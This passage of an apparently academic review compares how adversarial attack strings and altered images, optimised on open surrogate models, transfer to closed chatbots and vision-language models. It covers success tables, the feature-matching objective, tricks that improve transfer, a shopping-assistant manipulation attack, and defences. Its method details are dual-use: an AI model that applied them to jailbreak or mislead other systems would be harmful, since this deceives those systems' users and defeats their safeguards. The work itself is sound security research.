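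Papers that name the same model may also have tested different versions of it. Zou and colleagues attacked version 0301 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while *Guiding not Forcing* used version 0125. Shah and colleagues remark that ChatGPT had already changed considerably since Vicuna's developers collected its answers, so the connection between Vicuna and later versions of GPT-3.5 is weaker than it sounds.

High success rates can also mislead when they count every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. When Shah and colleagues used the surrogates trained on GPT-4's answers, 89.7% of GPT-4's replies contained no refusal phrase, but people judged only 1.0% of attempts successful. For the original Vicuna strings on GPT-3.5, the rate fell from 48.7% to 4.9% when people judged the replies. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found a smaller gap on an open model, Qwen 2.5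 0.5B, where the success rate was 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies.

Judges can also miss successful attacks. Huang and colleagues found that their judge model often overlooked harmful answers written in foreign languages or as code. This happened two to three times as often with their new attack as with older ones, so their reported success rates may be too low.

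Extra tries can also raise the rates. When Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 50 strings worked, plain Greedy Coordinate Gradient rose from 20% to 70% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed at 2% on GPT-4o. More tries widened the gap between the two models, even though the strings and targets were the same.

A careful test can show whether a particular string works on a particular service at a particular time. To attribute a failure to the model itself, a researcher would need to test it without its filters and hidden instructions, which normally only the developer can do. Outsiders could at least compare each attack string with random strings of the same length. Li and Liu found that, on open models, random strings did almost as well as optimised ones in a single attempt, so optimisation may contribute little to some successes on closed models.

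None of these tests reveals the target's input gradients or its complexity. The evidence on the three regularities is therefore indirect.

### Complexity and lineage in the choice of surrogate

Together, the studies of closed models cover three families of surrogate models, and most of the studies include some version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) adds results for attack strings from Llama 2.

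| Study | Surrogate | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Shah and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna 7B | 30% | 0% |
| *Guiding not Forcing* | Llama 2 7B | 57.3% | 6.7% |
| *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* | Llama 2 | 15.5% | 17.0% |
| *Guiding not Forcing* | Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 5.8% |
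| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 20% | 0% |

Rates for the same surrogate vary more between studies than rates for different surrogates vary within *Guiding not Forcing*. The studies used different requests, judges, model versions and ways of choosing a string, so the table cannot show which surrogate is best, and a single published rate is weak evidence of how good a surrogate is.

Only *Guiding not Forcing* compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 directly, under the same conditions. Llama 2 was about ten points ahead on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the standard deviations across three repetitions were nearly 20 points. With the paper's improved loss, Llama 2 led by 80.2% to 72.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 16.7% to 13.5% on GPT-4, differences that could also be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have tested the surrogate regularity, because nobody has measured which model is less complex.

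*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* provides the best evidence on surrogate size, from an experiment on open models. Within the Vicuna family, attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were similar in size. If size is a proxy for complexity, this is closer to the classical result for poisoning, where the best surrogate matches the target's complexity, than to the result for evasion, where simpler surrogates work better. But the attack also queried the target during its search, so the experiment did not test transfer alone.

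A model's lineage is easier to look up than its complexity, but it has not proved a reliable guide to choosing a surrogate. The natural surrogate for OpenAI's closed models would now be the company's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that a direct attack on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only 4.0% of harmful requests and 12.3% of a separate set of coding requests. The search was fairly short, but an attacker who cannot find strings that work on the surrogate has none to transfer to the closed models.

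The *LoFT* experiment also comes closest to testing the gradient regularity on closed models. Shah and colleagues reasoned that if a surrogate imitates its target near the harmful requests, the two models' losses should have similar shapes there, so attack strings found on the surrogate should work on the target. This is close to saying that their gradients should align. The predicted improvement appeared on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, and was barely detectable on Claude. Nobody could measure the closed models' gradients, so it is unclear whether the regularity failed or training the surrogate did not bring the gradients closer together.

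### Smaller closed models as targets

If the target regularity held for closed models and size were a fair measure of complexity, smaller versions of a model should resist transferred attacks better. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, but those it calls "mini" are presumably smaller, and none of three comparisons shows them resisting better. Huang and colleagues' best nonsensical string succeeded equally often on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On a set of 200 requests, their best readable prompt succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 56% on GPT-4o. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both resisted the prompt injection strings almost completely.

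GPT-3.5 was usually easier to attack than GPT-4, though Zou and colleagues' Vicuna strings succeeded equally often on both, and *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* found GPT-4 slightly easier to attack. If GPT-3.5 is the simpler model, the usual order is the opposite of what the regularity predicts. But GPT-4 is newer and has probably had more safety training, which could hide any protection that simplicity gives GPT-3.5.

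Training seems to matter more than size. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models, nine of them closed, and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size, because success rates were similar within a model family and very different between families. Most of those attacks were not transferred strings, but the same pattern appeared when surrogate-assisted attacks were used on the open Vicuna and Llama 2 models, where the smallest Llama 2 model resisted much better than the largest Vicuna.

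## Attack images sent to closed vision-language models

Image jailbreaks rarely transfer, but attacks that aim only to make a model misdescribe a picture have been far more successful. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues optimised altered images entirely on open-weight models, then sent them to five recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. On average, 66.7% of the images led the model to describe a different picture that the researchers had chosen.

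Their method is a form of feature matching. It tests transfer more cleanly than attack strings do, because a request to describe a harmless photograph rarely triggers refusals or content filters.

### How feature matching works

Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe a photograph of a harbour as if it showed a cat. Vision encoders usually give pictures with similar content features that point in similar directions. The attacker therefore changes the pixels of the harbour photograph until its features point in nearly the same direction as the cat's. Let x be the harbour photograph, t the cat photograph (the chosen image), δ the change to the pixels, and f₁ to f_M the surrogate encoders. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

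[cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + … + cos(f_M(x + δ), f_M(t))] / M

as large as possible, while no colour value changes by more than ε. Most of the studies below set ε to 16 brightness levels out of 255. If the closed model's encoder reacts as the surrogates do, the language model behind it receives the features of a cat and describes a cat.

The surrogates are mostly versions of CLIP, encoders that learnt to match pictures with captions. Early attacks of this kind barely worked on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the failed attacks spread their changes evenly over the picture and added no recognisable detail. About a fifth of the models' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the altered picture at each step, enlarges it, and matches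 it to the chosen image or a crop of it.

M-Attack used three CLIP models as surrogates and, in a test on 100 images, succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Matching the whole attack image to the whole target image gave a higher cosine similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the closed models. Zou and colleagues had seen similar overfitting to surrogates with attack strings.

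Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that M-Attack's gradients were very unstable. When two crops of the same image overlapped by less than 80% of their combined area, their input gradients on the same encoder had a cosine similarity below 0.1. These encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of square patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels puts different pixels into each patch and can change the whole gradient. ResNet-50, an older design without such a grid, had much steadier gradients.

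Their improved method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over several crops at each step. Suppose each crop's gradient is a common direction plus a deviation with variance σ², and the deviations have an average correlation of ρ. The average over K crops then has a variance of roughly

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

With ρ = 0.2, ten crops reduce the variance to 28% of its original value, but no number of crops can bring it below 20%.

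This instability complicates any test of the gradient regularity. If shifting a picture by a few pixels can turn an encoder's gradient almost perpendicular to its original direction, the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients at a single picture is weak evidence about either model. A closed service that resizes the picture could change the cosine completely. A fair measurement would first have to average each model's gradient over many crops.

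*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a wider range of surrogates. Its attack, MPCAttack, combines CLIP encoders with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. The attack succeeded on 78.4% of pictures with GPT-4o, 88.0% with GPT-5 and 78.9% with Gemini 2.0, but only 8.2% with Claude 3.5. Jia and colleagues use the same five surrogates and match small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole.

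### Success rates on recent models

Zhao and colleagues' latest tests, from October 2026, include the newest targets. They used 100 image pairs, a limit of 16 levels, and GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. The last column shows M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack's surrogates.

| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2, wider surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 48% | 74% |
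| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 100% | 99% |

Jia and colleagues tested eleven closed models with 1,000 pairs each. They used the same limit of 16 levels, gave all three methods the same surrogates, and had GPT-4o judge the descriptions.

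| Target | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
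| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The results depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the picture. Against the three GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on at most 20% of pictures with a limit of 4 levels and on 44% to 51% with a limit of 8. Larger changes are also easier to notice. Volunteers whom Zhao and colleagues asked to look for alterations spotted 27% of the altered pictures at 8 levels and 42% at 16.

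Small samples are a bigger problem than they appear from the tables. Zhao and colleagues report 76% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in one comparison and 58% in another, under what appear to be the same settings. With 1,000 pairs, the rate was 61%. In Jia and colleagues' tests on six models, all three methods averaged about ten points higher on 100 pairs than on 1,000. The rise was the same for methods that other groups had designed, so it probably occurred because the images in the smaller set were easier to attack, rather than because the new method was tuned to them.

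### The judge's threshold

In these studies, the closed model describes both the altered picture and the chosen image, and a judge model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for success at 0.3, as do Li, Zhao and colleagues, whereas Jia and colleagues set it at 0.5. Jia and colleagues tell their judge that a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions share a general theme but differ in content.

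*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a 5.5% success rate for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 38.3% at the lower threshold in Jia and colleagues' test. The average similarity was almost the same in both, at 0.35 and 0.36, so the gap comes mainly from the threshold. The altered pictures evidently make GPT-5.4 mention something related to the chosen image much more often than they make it give an equivalent description.

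Zhao and colleagues also compare the descriptions with keywords that people wrote for each chosen image. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 had a success rate of 97% according to the judge, but only 48% of the descriptions contained every keyword. On GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60% and 20%.

Even at the lenient 0.3 threshold, accidental matches must be rare, because AttackVLM, an early method that matches whole pictures on a single encoder, never scored above 5% on the six models. Accidental matches are more common under the loosest keyword measure, which requires about a quarter of the keywords. AttackVLM scored between 11% and 18% on that measure, although it hardly worked.

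### Simpler surrogates

The surrogate regularity implies that less complex encoders should make better surrogates than more complex ones in the same family. Zhao and colleagues report results that can be used to test this, though that was not their aim. They altered 1,000 pictures using each of ten encoders and scored how well the match carried over to the other nine. Three of the ten were the Small, Base and Large versions of DINOv2, which use the same patch size.

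On the seven encoders outside the DINOv2 family, images made with the Small version scored 0.36 on average, those made with Base 0.35 and those made with Large 0.31. Small scored best on five of the seven encoders, and Large scored worst on six. If size is a fair measure of complexity within this family, the surrogate regularity holds here. Few other comparisons use surrogates that differ in little except size.

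There is no sign that the smaller encoder's advantage carries over to closed models. Zhao and colleagues combined three CLIP encoders with either DINOv2 Small or DINOv2 Base. With Small, the attack succeeded on 97% of pictures against GPT-4o, 59% against Claude 3.7 and 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Base, the rates were 98%, 63% and 96%. The test used 100 pairs, so these differences could be due to chance, and the three CLIP encoders probably account for most of the success in both cases.

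As with image jailbreaks, attackers can make an attack less dependent on one model's quirks without changing the surrogate, for example by averaging the gradient over crops. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) filter fine patterns out of the gradient, reasoning that these are mostly specific to the surrogate. With three CLIP surrogates and 1,000 pairs, their method beat M-Attack-V2 by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The filter accounts for only part of these gains, because they also changed which features the attack matches and ran M-Attack-V2 without the extra images it normally uses.

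Varying the picture's brightness and colour during optimisation has a comparable effect. When Jia and colleagues left this step out, their average success rate on six closed models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, the largest drop from removing any one part of their method.

### Surrogates that match the target

The best surrogate depends on the target. Zhao and colleagues attacked three closed models with pairs of encoders. Both encoders in a pair had the same patch size, which is the width in pixels of the squares an encoder divides an image into.

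| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

The surrogate pair with 32-pixel patches was the worst choice for GPT-4o and Gemini but by far the best for Claude. No ranking of surrogates by complexity could have predicted this, because the ranking would be the same for every target. The result looks more like the gradient regularity, in which success depends on how well the surrogate matches the particular target. Claude 3.7 may have had an encoder with large patches, or its service may have removed fine detail by shrinking or smoothing images, but an outsider cannot tell which.

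An attacker could use this by trying a few pictures from each pair to see which pair works. That would measure transfer, but it would predict transfer only if the best pair stayed the same in the provider's next model. Nobody has reported the patch-size comparison on the newest Claude models.

### More surrogates and more varied ones

When the target is unknown, attackers usually combine encoders to look for one direction that works on all of them. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that success rises steadily with the number of surrogates, and they exceeded 90% on GPT-4o by adding more. If each encoder's gradient also consists of a shared direction and its own deviation, the formula for averaging crops may explain this rise, and the benefit of each added encoder should shrink as the number grows. With ρ = 0.2, the variance falls to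 60% of its single-encoder value with two encoders and to 40% with four.

Qian and Kang's *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (April 2026) describes an attack that alters the picture of an expensive product so that a shopping assistant picks it despite an instruction to buy the cheapest. They tested it in 200 scenarios with two products each, changing pixel values by at most 8 levels. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with one surrogate model and 16% with another. Using both raised the rate to 41%, and using four gave 45%. Without an attack, GPT-4o chose the expensive product 2% of the time. The increase from one surrogate to two is far too large to be chance, but 200 scenarios are too few to distinguish 41% from 45%.

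Qian and Kang call these figures descriptive and warn that they come from a simplified task with a single decision. The attacker also knows where the product will appear on the screen, which a real seller might not.

Adding surrogates helps only if the attack uses them well. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a study of attacks on CLIP encoders, going from one surrogate to 16 improved transfer with the paper's own loss but made little difference with an earlier loss designed for CLIP. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.4% with three surrogates and 60.0% to 74.9% with one or two. Even with one surrogate, its method beat an older method that reached 46.2% with three.

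Zhao and colleagues provide the best comparison of surrogate variety with attack method because they changed one at a time. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to four CLIP encoders raised M-Attack-V2's success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. Using M-Attack-V2 instead of MPCAttack with identical surrogates raised success on those models by 24 to 32 points. Nearly every attack succeeded on Claude, Grok and Gemini, so the comparison could not show a difference there.

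Variety probably matters because similar encoders share quirks. Qian and Kang's attack succeeded 82% of the time on a model with a CLIP encoder, compared with 52% for EVA-CLIP, 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT. Qian and Kang describe this as a preliminary check, and they designed their attack around CLIP, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, one would expect a drop if part of the attack exploits features that only CLIP encoders have.

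### Smaller and larger targets

According to the target regularity, simpler models should resist transferred images better. Providers do not publish the sizes of their models, so the tests allow only rough comparisons. Claude Opus is presumably larger than Claude Sonnet, and in Jia and colleagues' tests Opus 4.8 was easier to mislead than Sonnet 4.6, by 5 to 11 points for each of the six attacks that had any real success. This fits the regularity, but the two models belong to different generations, and generation matters too, since Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the presumably smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were within two points of each other for all three methods in the table.

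With 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 61% of pictures with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53% with GPT-6 Astra. The order was reversed for FOA-Attack, an earlier method by Jia and colleagues, which succeeded on 24% with Luna and 36% with Astra. If the more vulnerable of two models depends on the attack, no property of the models alone, including their complexity, can predict which one it will be.

Open-weight models have known sizes, so attack success can be compared with size. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 82.1% of pictures with Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 82.3% with a version ten times larger. On InternVL3, it succeeded on 91.0% with 14 billion parameters and 87.1% with 78 billion, while the older M-Attack fell from 66.1% to 44.0%. If size stands for complexity, the Qwen results don't support the regularity and the InternVL3 results contradict it.

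Total size is a poor measure here because most of a large vision-language model's parameters are in the language model, whereas feature matching acts on the vision encoder. Comparing vision encoders would be fairer. In Zhao and colleagues' scores for DINOv2 as a target, pictures from other families averaged 0.20 on the Small version and 0.15 on Large, which again seems to go against the regularity. But the two averages may not be comparable, because unrelated pictures may have a higher cosine in one encoder than in another. Demontis and colleagues refused to compare gradient sizes across learning algorithms for a similar reason. Comparing surrogates on one target encoder avoids this difference between encoders.

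### Claude, GPT and Gemini

Attack success rates differ widely between providers, but the ranking has changed over time. In Li, Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 was by far the hardest model to steer, with a success rate of 8.2% compared with 88.0% for GPT-5. By October 2026 the positions had reversed. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 60% with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Jia and colleagues also found OpenAI's models the hardest in their 2026 tests.

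A change of encoder or image processing explains this more simply than complexity does, since complexity would require Anthropic's models to have become much more complex relative to OpenAI's over that period. The patch-size results also support this explanation, because Claude 3.7 was hard to mislead with most surrogates but fairly easy to mislead with one kind.

Claude 3.5's resistance also depended on the attacker's goal, so it would be wrong to call the model robust in general. Li, Xu and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model's description of the altered picture no longer matches its description of the original. Two weak attacks succeeded on 36% and 42% of pictures with Claude 3.5, but on only 5% to 13% with the GPT and Gemini models. Some of this may be ordinary variation between two descriptions. MPCAttack, by contrast, succeeded on 66.7% of pictures with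 Claude 3.5 and at least 97.6% with the others. In Qian and Kang's shopping task, Claude 3.5 was misled almost as often as GPT-4o, at 35% compared with 41%.

Image processing alone can produce differences of this size. Jia and colleagues passed altered pictures through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its immediate neighbourhood, before sending them to six closed models. The filter reduced M-Attack-V2's average success rate from 63.8% to 34.3%, a drop nearly as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 for the same attack. JPEG compression reduced it only to 55.7%. Zhao and colleagues tried a stronger defence in which a separate model partly redraws the picture. At the higher of two settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded no more than 8% of the time on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

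Resolution could matter in the same way. Jia and colleagues start from 224 × 224 pixel images, which a service may enlarge, cut into tiles or shrink before encoding. These operations are unrelated to the model's complexity. Only the providers could rule them out as an explanation for GPT-6's greater resistance, by sending the same processed image directly to each encoder.

Reasoning before answering makes little difference to whether the attack succeeds. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of pictures against GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3 sometimes flagged something odd, zoomed in on it, and still described the attacker's chosen image. GPT-5's successors are much harder to mislead at low effort, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of their improvement.

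### Why misdescriptions transfer and jailbreaks mostly do not

Feature matching works on closed models whose encoders outsiders have never seen, but the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues failed to transfer even between open-weight models with the same encoder. The most plausible explanation is that an attack can make a model misdescribe an image just by producing the right features in its encoder, which the language model then describes as usual, while a jailbreak must also overcome the model's refusal.

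In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divide transfer into two steps. An attack on an encoder transfers to a complete model only if the altered picture changes the features in the target's encoder and those features then change the language model's answer. Feature matching makes the second step easy, because language models have learnt to describe features such as those of a cat. But a jailbreak image may produce features unlike those of any ordinary picture, and another language model has no particular reason to react to them the same way.

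Several results support this account. M-Attack uses no language model during optimisation, yet it succeeds on models from several companies. The success rate did not change with a much larger language model in Qwen2.5-VL or with longer reasoning in GPT-5. Attacks using the pair of DINOv2 encoders, which never saw a caption, succeeded on 91% of pictures with GPT-4o, so the shared features do not depend on training with text. Zhao and colleagues observed that successful alterations contain clearer shapes from the chosen image, similar to the letter-like patterns in Cui and colleagues' image jailbreaks.

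Other evidence shows that shared features are too simple an explanation for transfer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the fifth of the picture that mattered most to each of several models. If two models chose their fifths at random, the overlap divided by the combined area would be about 0.11. It was 0.16 for SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, and 0.11, no better than chance, for LLaVA-1.5 and the same CLIP encoder. Models can therefore agree on what a picture shows while relying on different parts of it. AttackVLM's near-total failure is further evidence, since it also matches features, but on one encoder and without crops. Shared features make transfer possible, but the attacker still needs a search that finds them.

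The shopping attack is an intermediate case. Qian and Kang want a particular choice and not just a description, so they optimise partly through the surrogates' language models. Their images still transfer to closed models, but the attack doesn't have to overcome refusal, because the assistant is carrying out the user's instruction. This suggests that refusal is the obstacle for jailbreaks, and that steering the language model towards a particular answer is not always as hard.

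The account could be wrong, because the two kinds of attack have differed in their surrogates, limits and search methods as well as their goals, and nobody seems to have run both under the same conditions. Two experiments on open-weight models would test it. The first would attach different language models to one unchanged encoder and send them the same feature-matching images. If the account is right, the images should succeed about equally often on all of them. The second would take jailbreak images that fail on another model and measure whether they shift the features in that model's encoder as they do in the surrogate's. If the features hardly move, the encoder would be enough to explain the failure.
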